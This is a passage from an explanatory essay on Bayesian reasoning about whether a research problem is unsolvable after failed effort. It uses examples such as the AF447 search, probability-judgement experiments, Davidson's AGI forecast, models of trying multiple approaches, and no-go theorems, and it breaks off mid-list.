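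Laplace's rule was the more optimistic starting point but led to the more pessimistic forecast, a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036 compared with 6.3% for the other starting point. Davidson thought the rule had been too optimistic about the first few years, because such a transformative technology has rarely, if ever, come from so little effort. So whether a failure is strong evidence that a problem is unsolvable depends partly on whether it was reasonable to expect success by then.

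In the running example, the odds of unsolvability first double at 100,000 person-years, halfway along the range on a logarithmic scale. They double again at about 3.2 million and once more at about 18 million, because each doubling covers half the remaining distance to b on that scale. A person who starts at 20% would become 90% sure that the problem is unsolvable only after about 68 million person-years of failed effort. By then, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that no solution takes more than 100 million person-years.

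Failures usually come in stages, and we can update after each. The Bayes factor for a stage is the survival probability at its start divided by the survival probability at its end. Failure over the first 10,000 person-years has a Bayes factor of 1.5, and failure from there to 1 million has a Bayes factor of (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. The product is 3, the same as the table's figure for 1 million person-years. We get the same product however we divide the work into stages, provided we count each part once.

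*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes a real search that analysts treated in this way. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Searchers found no debris or bodies on the surface for almost six days, then failed to hear the flight recorders' locator beacons, and twice failed to find the wreckage with sonar. The analysts updated their probabilities for its location after each failure and used the result as the prior for the next step. French investigators used the final probabilities to plan the 2011 search, which found the wreckage. The wreckage had to be somewhere, so the failures only made other locations more likely, whereas failure to solve a research problem can also suggest that it has no solution.

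### Holding one probability constant

Few people do this short calculation correctly by intuition. Falk and colleagues tested 61 psychology undergraduates and high-school students on the desk problem and an equivalent one about a bus. In the bus problem, two tourists reach a stop at 11:30 p.m. and decide to wait no later than midnight. They know that 60% of routes still run this late. If theirs does, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. The correct probability that it will come by midnight falls to 5/9 after five minutes without a bus, 3/7 after fifteen and 1/5 after twenty-five. The probability that it will come in the next five minutes rises from 1/10 at the start to 1/9, 1/7 and 1/5 at those times.

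Each student answered one question about the desk and one about the bus. One question was about the overall chance of success, and the other was about the chance of success in the next drawer or the next five minutes. In some versions students gave numbers, and in others they said only whether the probability had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

Of the 61 students, 35 realised that the overall chance falls, and 27 realised that the immediate chance rises. Only 12 got both directions right. Nobody gave a correct set of three numbers. In a pilot study with 42 law students, 8 got both directions right, about the same proportion.

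Two mistakes accounted for two-thirds of the 122 answers. In 43 answers, the students kept the overall probability constant, so the letter still had an 80% chance of being in the desk no matter how many drawers were empty. In 38, they kept the probability of each drawer or interval constant, so each empty drawer lowered the desk's 80% by 10 percentage points. The table shows how each mistake affects the other probability.

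| Empty drawers | Letter in the desk: correct | Letter in the desk: each drawer kept at 10% | Letter in the next drawer: correct | Letter in the next drawer: desk kept at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 70% | 11.1% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 40% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 7 | 33% | 10% | 33.3% | 80% |

Both mistakes are easy to make about research. Suppose that 10 million person-years of work have failed in the running example. Someone who still puts the probability of unsolvability at 20% will think the next doubling has a 24% chance of success, twice the correct figure, and is likely to persist for too long. Someone who keeps the chance per doubling at 4% will count a little over three remaining doublings and conclude that the chance of ever succeeding is about 13%, when it is 40%. That person is likely to give up too soon.

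The students' explanations suggest why they made these mistakes. Many treated the probability as a fixed property of the desk, like its size or colour, rather than a description of what they knew. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" All of them had studied some introductory statistics, and several compared the search to a lottery or to the sex of successive babies. They had learned that a run of tails doesn't make heads more likely. That is true of a fair coin, where earlier results carry no information about the next one, but an empty drawer is evidence about where the letter is.

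The evidence that people make the same mistakes in ordinary life is less clear. Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2021), in *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, found that unemployed people did not lower their estimates of finding a job as they remained out of work. This looks like holding a probability constant. But He and Kircher (2024), in *Understanding Expectations in Job Search*, compared people's estimates for the next three months with their estimates for the next twelve, and inferred that job seekers expected their chances to fall by 18% with each further month of unemployment. Over the period of the surveys, the labour market kept improving more than job seekers had expected, and He and Kircher estimated that this raised job seekers' expectations by about 17% from one survey to the next, almost cancelling the expected fall. So an estimate that stays the same doesn't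 prove that someone has ignored a failure.

A different description of the desk problem helped many people solve it. One student, tested separately from the 61, had reached the right answers by imagining ten places for the letter, eight in the desk and two elsewhere. Falk and colleagues turned this into a version in which the desk has ten equally likely drawers, two of them locked. Of 54 people who tried it, 18 answered correctly. In a second group of 109, 44% correctly answered the questions about the unlocked drawers as a whole, and 67% correctly answered those about the next drawer. The next-drawer questions are easier because only the total number of remaining drawers changes, while in the others the number of unlocked drawers changes too.

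All of these people then tried the original bus problem, and none of them solved it, including the 68 in the second group who had just solved the equivalent desk problem. Falk and colleagues suggested that this was because the bus problem has no natural counterpart to the locked drawers. To create one, we would have to imagine that the bus is certain to come between 11:30 and 12:20 and that the tourists leave at midnight. But the tourists actually doubt whether the bus is running at all, which has nothing to do with the extra twenty minutes.

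Research problems are like the bus in this respect. The five locked drawers in the running example simplify the arithmetic, but they don't stand for five further doublings of effort, because no amount of work will open them if the problem is unsolvable.

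## How the answer depends on the assumed range and shape of difficulty

Every Bayes factor so far has come from one prior over difficulty, log-uniform between 100 and 100 million person-years. Two people who agree on q₀ and on how much work has failed can reach very different conclusions if they assume different distributions of difficulty.

### Five shapes and one failure

The Bayes factor for failure is 1/S(x) whatever the prior, so we only need the survival probability for each shape. Five common choices are:

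- exponential. Every unit of effort has the same known chance λ of success, and the Bayes factor is e^(λx).
- Laplace's rule. Every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what it is, and all values from 0 to 1 start out equally probable. The first trial then succeeds with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3 if the first failed, and so on. The chance that n trials all fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), so the Bayes factor is n + 1.
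- Pareto. Above a starting point x₀, the Bayes factor is (x/x₀)^α.
- log-uniform. The Bayes factor is ln(b/a)/ln(b/x).
- lognormal, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It has no simple formula, but a spreadsheet can calculate the Bayes factor numerically.

To compare the priors fairly, suppose that under each one, as in the running example, the problem has a 20% chance of being unsolvable and, if it is solvable, 100,000 person-years give an even chance of solving it. This fixes λ at ln 2 per 100,000 person-years and makes each of Laplace's trials 100,000 person-years long. A Pareto prior that starts at 100 person-years needs an α of about 0.1. The lognormal prior here has the same standard deviation as the log-uniform one, about 1.7 factors of ten.

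| Prior | Bayes factor at 10,000 | At 100,000 | At 1 million | At 10 million | Probability of unsolvability at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.07 | 2 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ | almost 100% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.1 | 2 | 11 | 101 | 96% |
| Lognormal | 1.4 | 2 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 67% |
| Log-uniform | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 60% |
| Pareto | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 44% |

(For a fraction of a trial, the table uses a smooth version of Laplace's rule, 1 + x/100,000.)

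The priors agree at 100,000 person-years because the chance of success by then is even under all of them. After that, the answer depends on how much probability each places on very large difficulties. The chance that a solvable problem would need more than 10 million person-years is 31% under the Pareto prior, 17% under the log-uniform, 12% under the lognormal and 1% under Laplace's rule. Under the exponential prior it is practically zero, so after 10 million person-years of failure the problem is almost certainly unsolvable.

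The exponential prior suits problems whose rate of success we know well, as we might for a routine process, but not problems of unknown difficulty. Davidson rejected its discrete equivalent for AGI because it implies that, if AGI is possible, the chance of success in the next year is the same after 10,000 years of failure as at the start.

Someone who can't decide between the shapes can give each a weight and update the weights after failure, as Davidson did to combine different models. With equal initial weights on the five priors, the average survival probability at 10 million person-years is 12.3%, so the Bayes factor is 8.1 and the probability of unsolvability is 67%. Averaging the last column gives 73%, which is too high because it keeps full weight on priors that gave success a high probability. If the problem is solvable, the Pareto prior now has about half the weight, Laplace's rule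 less than 2% and the exponential prior almost none.

### Moving the bounds

The bounds can matter as much as the shape. We can rewrite the log-uniform Bayes factor as

1 + ln(x/a)/ln(b/x),

which is one plus the number of doublings used up divided by the number still ahead. Raising b adds doublings ahead and weakens the update. Lowering a adds doublings that have already failed and strengthens it. The table shows the effect after 1 million person-years of failure, with q₀ still at 20%.

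| a (person-years) | b (person-years) | Bayes factor | Probability of unsolvability | Chance per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 million | 5 | 56% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 100 million | 3 | 43% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 10 billion | 2 | 33% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 10²⁰ | 1.3 | 24% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 million | 4 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 2 | 33% | 10.0% |

Setting b as high as 10²⁰ makes the problem more likely to be solvable, because a million person-years of failure are then almost no evidence against a solution. It also makes a solution in the near future less likely, because the chance of finding one per doubling of effort falls to 1.6%.

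As a approaches zero, the Bayes factor grows without bound, because the prior puts more and more of its probability on difficulties of no more than a few hours' work. Even lowering a from 100 person-years to one implies that a solvable problem had a 25% chance of being solved within the first 100 person-years. If nobody would have given it that chance beforehand, a is too low, and the calculation will count an unsurprising failure as evidence that the problem is unsolvable.

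Cosmologists have a similar problem with quantities that they know are small but can't distinguish from zero. One of these, called r, measures how much of the unevenness of the early universe took the form of gravitational waves. Data from the Planck satellite put r below roughly 0.06 but set no lower limit. *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio r and neutrino masses m_ν* (Hergt, Handley and colleagues, 2021) compares a model in which r is exactly zero with one in which r can vary. With the prior probability for r spread evenly between 0 and 1, the odds were about 20 to 1 in favour of zero. With it spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the two models were about equally likely.

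We can apply this to a research problem by treating r as 1/D. An unsolvable problem then has r = 0, and the data rule out large values of r just as failure rules out small difficulties. A uniform prior on r between 0 and 1 is the same as a Pareto prior on D with α = 1, which explains the strong result. Hergt and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the logarithmic prior. It has the same form as S(x) and gives the share of the logarithmic range that the data have not ruled out.

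Hergt and colleagues concluded that the arbitrary choice of the open-ended bound in a logarithmic prior is less of a problem than commonly assumed. When they moved the lower bound on r from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, the Bayes factor in favour of zero fell from about 2 to about 1.2, a small change given the numerical error in their estimates.

That is reassuring for research problems only when failed effort has covered a small part of the range, as in the Planck data. In the running example, 10 million person-years cover five of the six factors of ten. Raising b by five factors of ten after that much failed effort would lower the Bayes factor from 6 to 1.8 and the probability of unsolvability from 60% to 31%.

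### Choosing a and b

Few people have a clear idea of the least or the greatest effort a problem could conceivably need. It is easier to ask about less extreme values. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Imagine that work has not started, and assume that the problem is solvable.
2. Name an effort so small that you would give only a 10% chance that it is enough, and one so large that you would give only a 10% chance that it is not enough.
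3. Count the factors of ten between them. These cover the middle 80% of the range, so extend the range by one eighth of that number at each end to get a and b.
4. Check what the result implies for amounts of effort you can picture, such as ten people working for five years.

For example, someone might name 400 and 25 million person-years, which are 4.8 factors of ten apart. Extending the range by 0.6 factors of ten at each end gives about 100 and 100 million, the bounds of the running example. If the resulting 17% chance of success in the first 1,000 person-years seems too high, *a* should be higher.

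The range also has to pass Cotton-Barratt's test that no tenfold interval contains more than 30% of the probability. A log-uniform prior passes only if it covers at least 3.3 factors of ten, so b must be at least about 2,000 times a.

Cotton-Barratt described two cases in which people are very uncertain but a flat prior is still wrong. In the first, a task combines an unpredictable part with a routine part that is sure to take 1,000 units of effort. The difficulty then can't be below 1,000, and many of the plausible values may be just above it. In the second, a slow method is certain to work but takes 100,000 units, and a quicker one might exist. The prior then needs a spike at 100,000. q₀ should also be zero here, because we know a solution exists.

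If b is still hard to estimate, it is best to repeat the calculation with several values. If the probability of unsolvability changes a lot between them, the failure so far can't settle whether the problem is solvable.

### Davidson's forecast for AGI

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson applied this kind of reasoning to a real problem, the development of AGI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field. Each year, this person learned only how much had gone into AI research and that AGI did not yet exist. Davidson asked what they should believe about AGI in 2021.

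If every year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 after 64 failures. Davidson thought this was too high, because the rule also gives AGI a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten years of research. The results also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance for the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

Davidson therefore generalised the rule. The chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

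1/(N + n/v),

where 1/N is the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the very first trial succeeds, and v is the number of *virtual successes*. The name comes from a way of picturing the prior as a record of imaginary trials, some successful and some not, that took place before the real ones. The more imaginary successes there are, the less real failures change the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance for the next trial is 1/200 with one virtual success but 1/110 with ten. Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson preferred a v between 0.5 and 1.

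The first-trial probability affects the forecast most, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it:

- ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. Eleven successful examples had a median completion time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, Davidson's conservative estimate was 1/300.
- transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. A value above 1/100 for each would predict implausibly many breakthroughs per decade.
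- past developments that transformed work and society. These are so rare that the value should be below 1/130.
- notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year.

Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. If each calendar year is a trial, the central value gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research done, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing quickly, so many such trials would occur before 2036, and the central estimate rose to 8% for research and 15% for computing power.

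The final forecast combined these models. The central version gave each of the three definitions of a trial a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. The resulting probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. A pessimistic version, with 20% on impossibility and a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, gave 1% by 2036. An optimistic version, with 10% on impossibility, a first-trial probability of 1/100 and mostly later starting dates for serious research, gave 18% by 2036.

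### Why optimism can lead to pessimism

The model gives some probability to AGI being impossible, so its prior is a mixture, and we can check the update by hand. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI has not been built after n years, if it is possible, is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). The Bayes factor for impossibility is therefore 1 + n/(N − 1). The table starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and updates on 64 years of failure.

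| First-trial probability | Bayes factor | Probability that AGI is impossible, by 2020 | AGI by 2036, if possible | AGI by 2036, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.06 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 1.2 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 1.6 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 2.3 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/10 | 8.1 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 65 | 94% | 20% | 1.1% |

The last row differs from the figures Davidson gave in the forum discussion mentioned earlier, which were 92% for impossibility and 1.6% for AGI by 2036. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a survival probability of 1/65, so the odds of impossibility rise from 1:4 to 65:4, a probability of 94%. The same formula reproduces the figures in Davidson's report for all the other rows, so the 92% is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the argument.

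The overall chance of AGI by 2036 is highest when the first-trial probability is around 1/50. Above that, the update towards impossibility outweighs the greater initial optimism. Davidson saw the large updates at the bottom of the table as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

At the other end of the table, where the first-trial probability is 1/1,000, the 64 years of failure raise the probability of impossibility by only one percentage point. The forecast is low because it was already low in 1956. Davidson concluded that failure to build AGI so far could not by itself justify a forecast much below 5% for 2036. Anyone who gives a lower forecast must either have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years or be relying on other evidence.

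### The forecast five years later

By late 2026, some forecasters expected AI to advance much faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone close to Davidson's AGI. Davidson's formula gives about a 0.5% chance of AGI in 2026 or 2027, assuming calendar years as trials, a first-trial probability of 1/300 and no AGI by the end of 2025.

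These are forecasts too, and even AGI arriving next year would not refute an 8% chance by 2036. But recent experience favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

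Davidson deliberately excluded the evidence behind the newer forecasts from the 2021 model, including what AI systems could do, how quickly they were improving and what AI researchers believed. The model included the growth in research and computing power, but the only result it updates on is whether AGI exists yet. Each year without AGI therefore lowers its forecast for a fixed date. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI up to 2025 would lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

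Forecasters who looked at progress moved in the opposite direction. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because the length of coding tasks AI could complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, was doubling faster than the forecasters had thought. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and on AI companies' revenue. The November forecast followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself.

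Davidson recognised in 2021 that evidence of this kind could outweigh the model. At the time, it seemed to make AGI less likely in the next few years, because the best systems were far from matching people at most tasks. By 2026 it made AGI seem more likely. But someone who had started with a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, used Laplace's rule for the other 80% and counted only the years without AGI would have begun 2026 about 95% sure that it could never be built.

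## Counting effort: hours, approaches and partial progress

Defining a trial as a 1% increase in total research, instead of a calendar year, doubled Davidson's central forecast for AGI by 2036. The choice of unit matters for q(x) too. So far we have measured x in person-years, but for most problems nobody has kept count. Even with an accurate count, we wouldn't know how many different ideas people have tried.

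### Years, person-years and quality

A problem's age is easy to find out but is a poor measure of the effort spent on it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems that Paul Erdős posed. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although some had been solved years earlier. Many of the problems were obscure, and where Erdős's wording was ambiguous, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

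In July 2026, researchers announced within about a week of each other that a 30-year-old conjecture and a 153-year-old one were false (The Algorithmic Bridge, *The Month AI Conquered Math*). On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that each result had cost less than $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for its GPT-5.6 Sol model. A problem can stay open for decades because it is hard or because few people have tried it, and we can't tell which from its age.

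A problem's age is also a misleading measure of effort when its field is growing. If the amount of work per year doubles every five years, the total does too, so about half of all the work was done in the last five years.

Person-years account for how many people worked on a problem, but adding them up requires a record of failures, which people rarely publish. Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not report its own failures, and a commenter on Understanding AI guessed that the company had succeeded with at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried. The same gap exists for human work. When Epoch AI introduced its *FrontierMath* open problems, it asked, among other questions, how hard people had previously tried to solve the Erdős problems that AI had solved.

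A moderate error in x usually makes little difference. In the running example, q is 33% if 100,000 person-years of work have failed and 36% if the true figure is 200,000. A tenfold error would matter more, since a million person-years gives 43%. Errors also matter more near the upper bound, where doubling x from 10 million to 20 million raises q from 60% to 68%.

A person-year from an expert with modern software is worth more than one from a beginner working by hand, so we might give some work more weight, especially once AI systems do part of it. We then have to express the bounds a and b in the same adjusted units. Quality is also hard to judge without looking at results, but someone who dismisses every failed attempt as unserious will keep x close to zero and never learn from failure.

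Counting distinct approaches avoids counting the same idea twice. But a simple count gives an afternoon's attempt as much weight as a ten-year programme, and it is often unclear whether two attempts are different approaches or versions of the same one. We need a model that includes both the number of approaches and the effort spent on each.

### A model in which failure has two explanations

Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, provides one. It works as follows:

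- The solver can pay a cost c at any time to think of a new approach. Each approach is valid with probability ν₀, independently of the others, and otherwise flawed. The solver can't see which.
- The problem is hard with probability δ₀ and otherwise easy. The solver can't see this either.
- The solver has one unit of effort per unit of time to divide among the approaches found so far. Effort on a valid approach brings success at an average rate of λ_E if the problem is easy and a lower rate, λ_H, if it is hard. Effort on a flawed approach never brings success.
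- Success ends the work and is worth 1, but the solver discounts the future at a rate r, so it is better to succeed early.

When an approach fails, it may be flawed, or the problem may be hard. If the problem is easy, the chance that effort K on one approach brings no success is

S_E(K) = 1 − ν₀ + ν₀ · e^(−λ_E · K).

S_H(K) is the same with λ_H in place of λ_E. For a problem that the solver knows to be easy, the probability that an approach is valid after effort K has failed is

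ν₀ · e^(−λ_E · K) / S_E(K).

This depends only on the effort spent on that approach. The best policy is to work on one approach up to a fixed amount of effort, then move on to a new one and never go back. If the solver knows that the problem is hard, the policy is the same but the fixed amount is larger.

If the solver doesn't know the difficulty, failure on one approach also changes what to believe about the others. After effort K has failed on each of N approaches, the probability that the problem is hard is

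δ₀ · S_H(K)^N / [δ₀ · S_H(K)^N + (1 − δ₀) · S_E(K)^N].

With two approaches that have received efforts K₁ and K₂, the probability that approach 1 is valid is

ν₀ · [δ₀ · e^(−λ_H · K₁) · S_H(K₂) + (1 − δ₀) · e^(−λ_E · K₁) · S_E(K₂)] / [δ₀ · S_H(K₁) · S_H(K₂) + (1 − δ₀) · S_E(K₁) · S_E(K₂)].

The second formula contains K₂, so work on approach 2 changes the probability that approach 1 is valid.

### Why the solver returns to abandoned approaches

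In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast if the problem is easy (λ_E = 2, λ_H = 1). With r = 1 and c = 0.1, the best policy is to work on approach 1 until time 1.06 and then on approach 2 until time 2.12. If neither has succeeded, the solver divides effort between the two until time 2.25 and then starts a third.

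We can use the formulas to see what changes while the solver is working on approach 2.

| | At the start | After approach 1 has failed (time 1.06) | After approach 2 has also failed (time 2.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the problem is hard | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Probability that approach 1 is valid | 75% | 41% | 43% |
| Expected rate of success on approach 1 | 1.125 | 0.518 | 0.516 |
| Expected rate of success on a new approach | 1.125 | 1.050 | 0.981 |

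When approach 2 fails as well, the problem is more likely to be hard. A valid approach has a 35% chance of failing for as long as approach 1 did on a hard problem, but only a 12% chance on an easy one, so approach 1's failure is weaker evidence that it is flawed if the problem is hard. The expected rate of success on approach 1 still falls slightly, because valid approaches work more slowly on hard problems. But the prospects of a new approach fall much more, and a new approach also costs 0.1 to find, so it is worth giving the old approaches more time first.

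Wu proves that this pattern continues. The solver gives each new approach as much effort as each earlier one has had, then works on all of them together up to a higher limit before looking for another approach. The limit rises with each new approach, but always stays between the best limit for a problem known to be easy and the best limit for one known to be hard.

Researchers may abandon an approach because something else looks better at the time, so the date they stopped is a poor guide to whether they had exhausted it.

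### Slow or impossible

So far a hard problem has only been slower to solve. Wu has one theorem for this case and another for the case where "hard" means impossible, and they lead to different behaviour:

- If λ_H is above zero, the solver never stops generating new approaches, however many have failed.
- If λ_H is zero, there is a maximum number of approaches. Once the solver has generated that many, it only continues with the ones it has (in the model, effort itself is free).

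The difference arises after an approach has received a great deal of effort. If a hard problem is merely slow to solve, a valid approach would eventually have worked, so the solver becomes almost certain that the approach is flawed. A flawed approach is equally likely to fail whether the problem is easy or hard, so the probability that the problem is hard falls back towards δ₀. In the example above, it rises to 60% and would return to 50% if the solver persisted with approach 1 indefinitely. Since the solver was willing to try an approach at the initial probability, they will eventually be willing to try another.

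If a hard problem is impossible, every approach will fail, even one that looks valid. Each exhausted approach then permanently raises the probability that the problem is impossible. A new approach is worth finding only if the problem is solvable, and at some point the chance of that is too small to justify the effort.

The impossible case is the one that matters for q. Wu's δ₀ corresponds to our q₀, the point mass on that case. S_H(K) equals 1 there because no amount of effort can solve an unsolvable problem.

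### One exhausted approach or ten

Suppose that q₀ is 20% and that, if the problem is solvable, each approach has a 10% chance of being valid. Once an approach has had enough work that it would almost certainly have succeeded if it were valid, S_E(K) has fallen to its minimum of 0.9. The Bayes factor for failure is then 1/0.9, or 1.11, which raises the odds of unsolvability from 1:4 to 1.11:4 and q to 22%. Another thousand years of work on the same approach would not raise q above 22%.

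For n exhausted approaches, the Bayes factor is 1/0.9ⁿ.

| Exhausted approaches | Chance that a solvable problem is still open | Probability of unsolvability | Chance that the next approach is valid and the problem solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 22% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 59% | 30% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 35% | 42% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 98% | 0.2% |

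The last column also shows why the solver eventually stops. Suppose that a solution is worth $1 million, finding a new approach costs $50,000, and the solver is in no hurry. The next approach is worth trying if it has at least a 5% chance of success. That chance falls below 5% after 14 approaches have failed, when q has reached 52%. If hard problems could always be solved and only took longer, each new approach would have a 10% chance of success no matter how many had failed.

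How researchers divide their time therefore has a large effect on q. Suppose a valid approach takes 1,000 person-years on average to succeed, and 10,000 person-years have failed. If they all went into one approach, q is 22%. If they were spread evenly over ten approaches, q is 32%, and over a hundred, 39%. Wu derives the same result for a version of the model in which the number of approaches varies continuously. If two solvers have worked for the same time without success, the one who has explored more approaches should be more pessimistic. But this assumes that work on an approach is productive from the first day. If people need years to learn a method before they can use it, they may learn very little from a hundred brief attempts.

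Exhausting ten approaches gives a Bayes factor of 2.9. Counting by hours, it takes about 800,000 person-years of failure to reach the same factor in the running example. When the two counts disagree, the better estimate depends on how the work was distributed. If most of the 800,000 person-years went into a single idea, the probability that the problem is unsolvable is closer to 22% than to 42%.

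The 10% is a guess, and some approaches are more likely to be valid than others. Wu notes that a solver should start with the most likely ones, and researchers presumably try to. We can account for these differences by giving each approach its own probability and multiplying the Bayes factors. An approach with a 40% chance of being valid has a Bayes factor of 1/0.6, so exhausting it raises q from 20% to 29%, about as much as exhausting five approaches with a 10% chance each.

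We may also be unsure how common valid approaches are. Suppose each approach has a 19% chance of being valid for half of solvable problems and a 1% chance for the other half. The average is still 10%, but ten exhausted approaches now raise q to only 33%, because the failures could also mean that valid approaches are rare. Wu extends the model to cover this kind of difficulty, provided that harder problems call for more patience with each approach.

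### A hundred teams with one idea

The formula 1/0.9ⁿ holds only if the approaches succeed or fail independently. If a hundred teams exhaust a hundred independent approaches, q is over 99.9%, but if they all pursue the same idea, it is at most 22%.

Repetition still has some value, because a team may fail through bad luck or a mistake. Suppose a team pursuing a valid idea has a 50% chance of making it work. One team's failure then raises q from 20% to 20.8%, and a hundred independent failures with the same idea raise it to 21.7%, about as much as two failures with different ideas would.

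Attempts that look different may still share an assumption. Suppose that a hundred approaches all rely on the same theory, which has a 50% chance of being right if the problem is solvable. If the theory is right, each approach has a 20% chance of being valid, and if it is wrong, none of them is. Each approach therefore has a 10% chance of being valid if the problem is solvable, as before. But even then, there is at least a 50% chance that all the approaches fail, however many there are. So the Bayes factor can't exceed 2, and q can't exceed 33%.

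Before counting failed approaches, we should ask whether they share an assumption that could make them all fail. If the researchers trained in the same methods, read the same papers and competed for the same grants, their failures are probably less independent than they appear. An attempt that doesn't rely on the shared assumption can be more informative than another fifty that do.

### Solved sub-problems and near misses

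The threshold model treats every year before the solution the same. In practice, researchers solve parts of a problem, come close, or find out why a method fails, and these results can raise or lower q. As with failure, the change depends on how likely each result would be if the problem were solvable, compared with if it weren't.

Partial progress on a problem lowers q only if it removes some of the reasons to think that the problem might be impossible. Suppose that a solution needs two independent parts, each with a 10.6% chance of being impossible. The chance that at least one is impossible is 20%, as in the running example, and completing one part lowers q to 10.6%. But if the first part was already known to be possible and the second had a 20% chance of being impossible, completing the first leaves q at 20%, even if that was most of the work.

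Near misses can mislead for a similar reason. In the 1960s, physicists wanted to unify two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries involve space and time, such as the laws of physics staying the same when we move an experiment to another place. Internal symmetries involve the identity of particles, such as the strong force treating protons and neutrons alike. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) describes how the SU(6) theory brought particles with different spins (a property linked to external symmetry) into one family. But SU(6) left out relativity, and attempts to make it fully relativistic failed.

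SU(6) was an encouraging result, but an approximate unification might well have existed even if an exact one did not. A near miss lowers q only to the extent that it is less likely when a problem is unsolvable than when it is solvable.

### When a theorem rules out the goal

The physicists' failures led to theorems. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the two kinds of symmetry can exist side by side but can't mix. This ended most work on the question. Yet between 1971 and 1974, three groups with other aims mixed them, producing what is now called supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had assumed, without listing it as a condition, that the symmetries form a structure called a Lie algebra. The three groups used a more general structure, which had been in the mathematical literature since the mid-1950s. None of their original papers mentioned the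 theorem.

Dardashti concludes that such a theorem shows only that a goal conflicts with a set of assumptions. The assumptions include physical claims, the mathematics used to express them and the theory in which the proof takes place. We can resolve the conflict by giving up either the goal or one of the assumptions.

Suppose a theorem proves a goal impossible under some assumption, and we think there is an even chance that any solution would have to satisfy that assumption. If we would still put 20% on the problem being unsolvable when a solution doesn't have to satisfy it, then q, the probability that the problem is unsolvable, is now 50% + 50% × 20% = 60%. This is much higher than 20%, but well short of certainty.

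People can take decades to notice a weak assumption. John von Neumann published a proof in 1932 that no theory with hidden variables, meaning unobserved properties that would fix the outcomes of measurements, could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of his premises amounted to what he wanted to prove. In 1963, two physicists who didn't know of this objection still described the proof as decisive. John Bell showed in 1966 that the proof did not justify the conclusion people had drawn from it. Dardashti notes, however, that philosophers still disagree about what von Neumann meant to claim.

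### When a barrier rules out a method

The computer scientist Richard Lipton uses the term "no-go theorem" differently. For physicists, as Lipton (2013), in *No-Go Theorems*, explains, it usually means that some physical state or action is impossible. Lipton applies it to results showing that a certain style of argument can't prove something. The best-known examples concern P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Researchers have tried to prove it for half a century. *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* (2017) lists three barriers to the main techniques:

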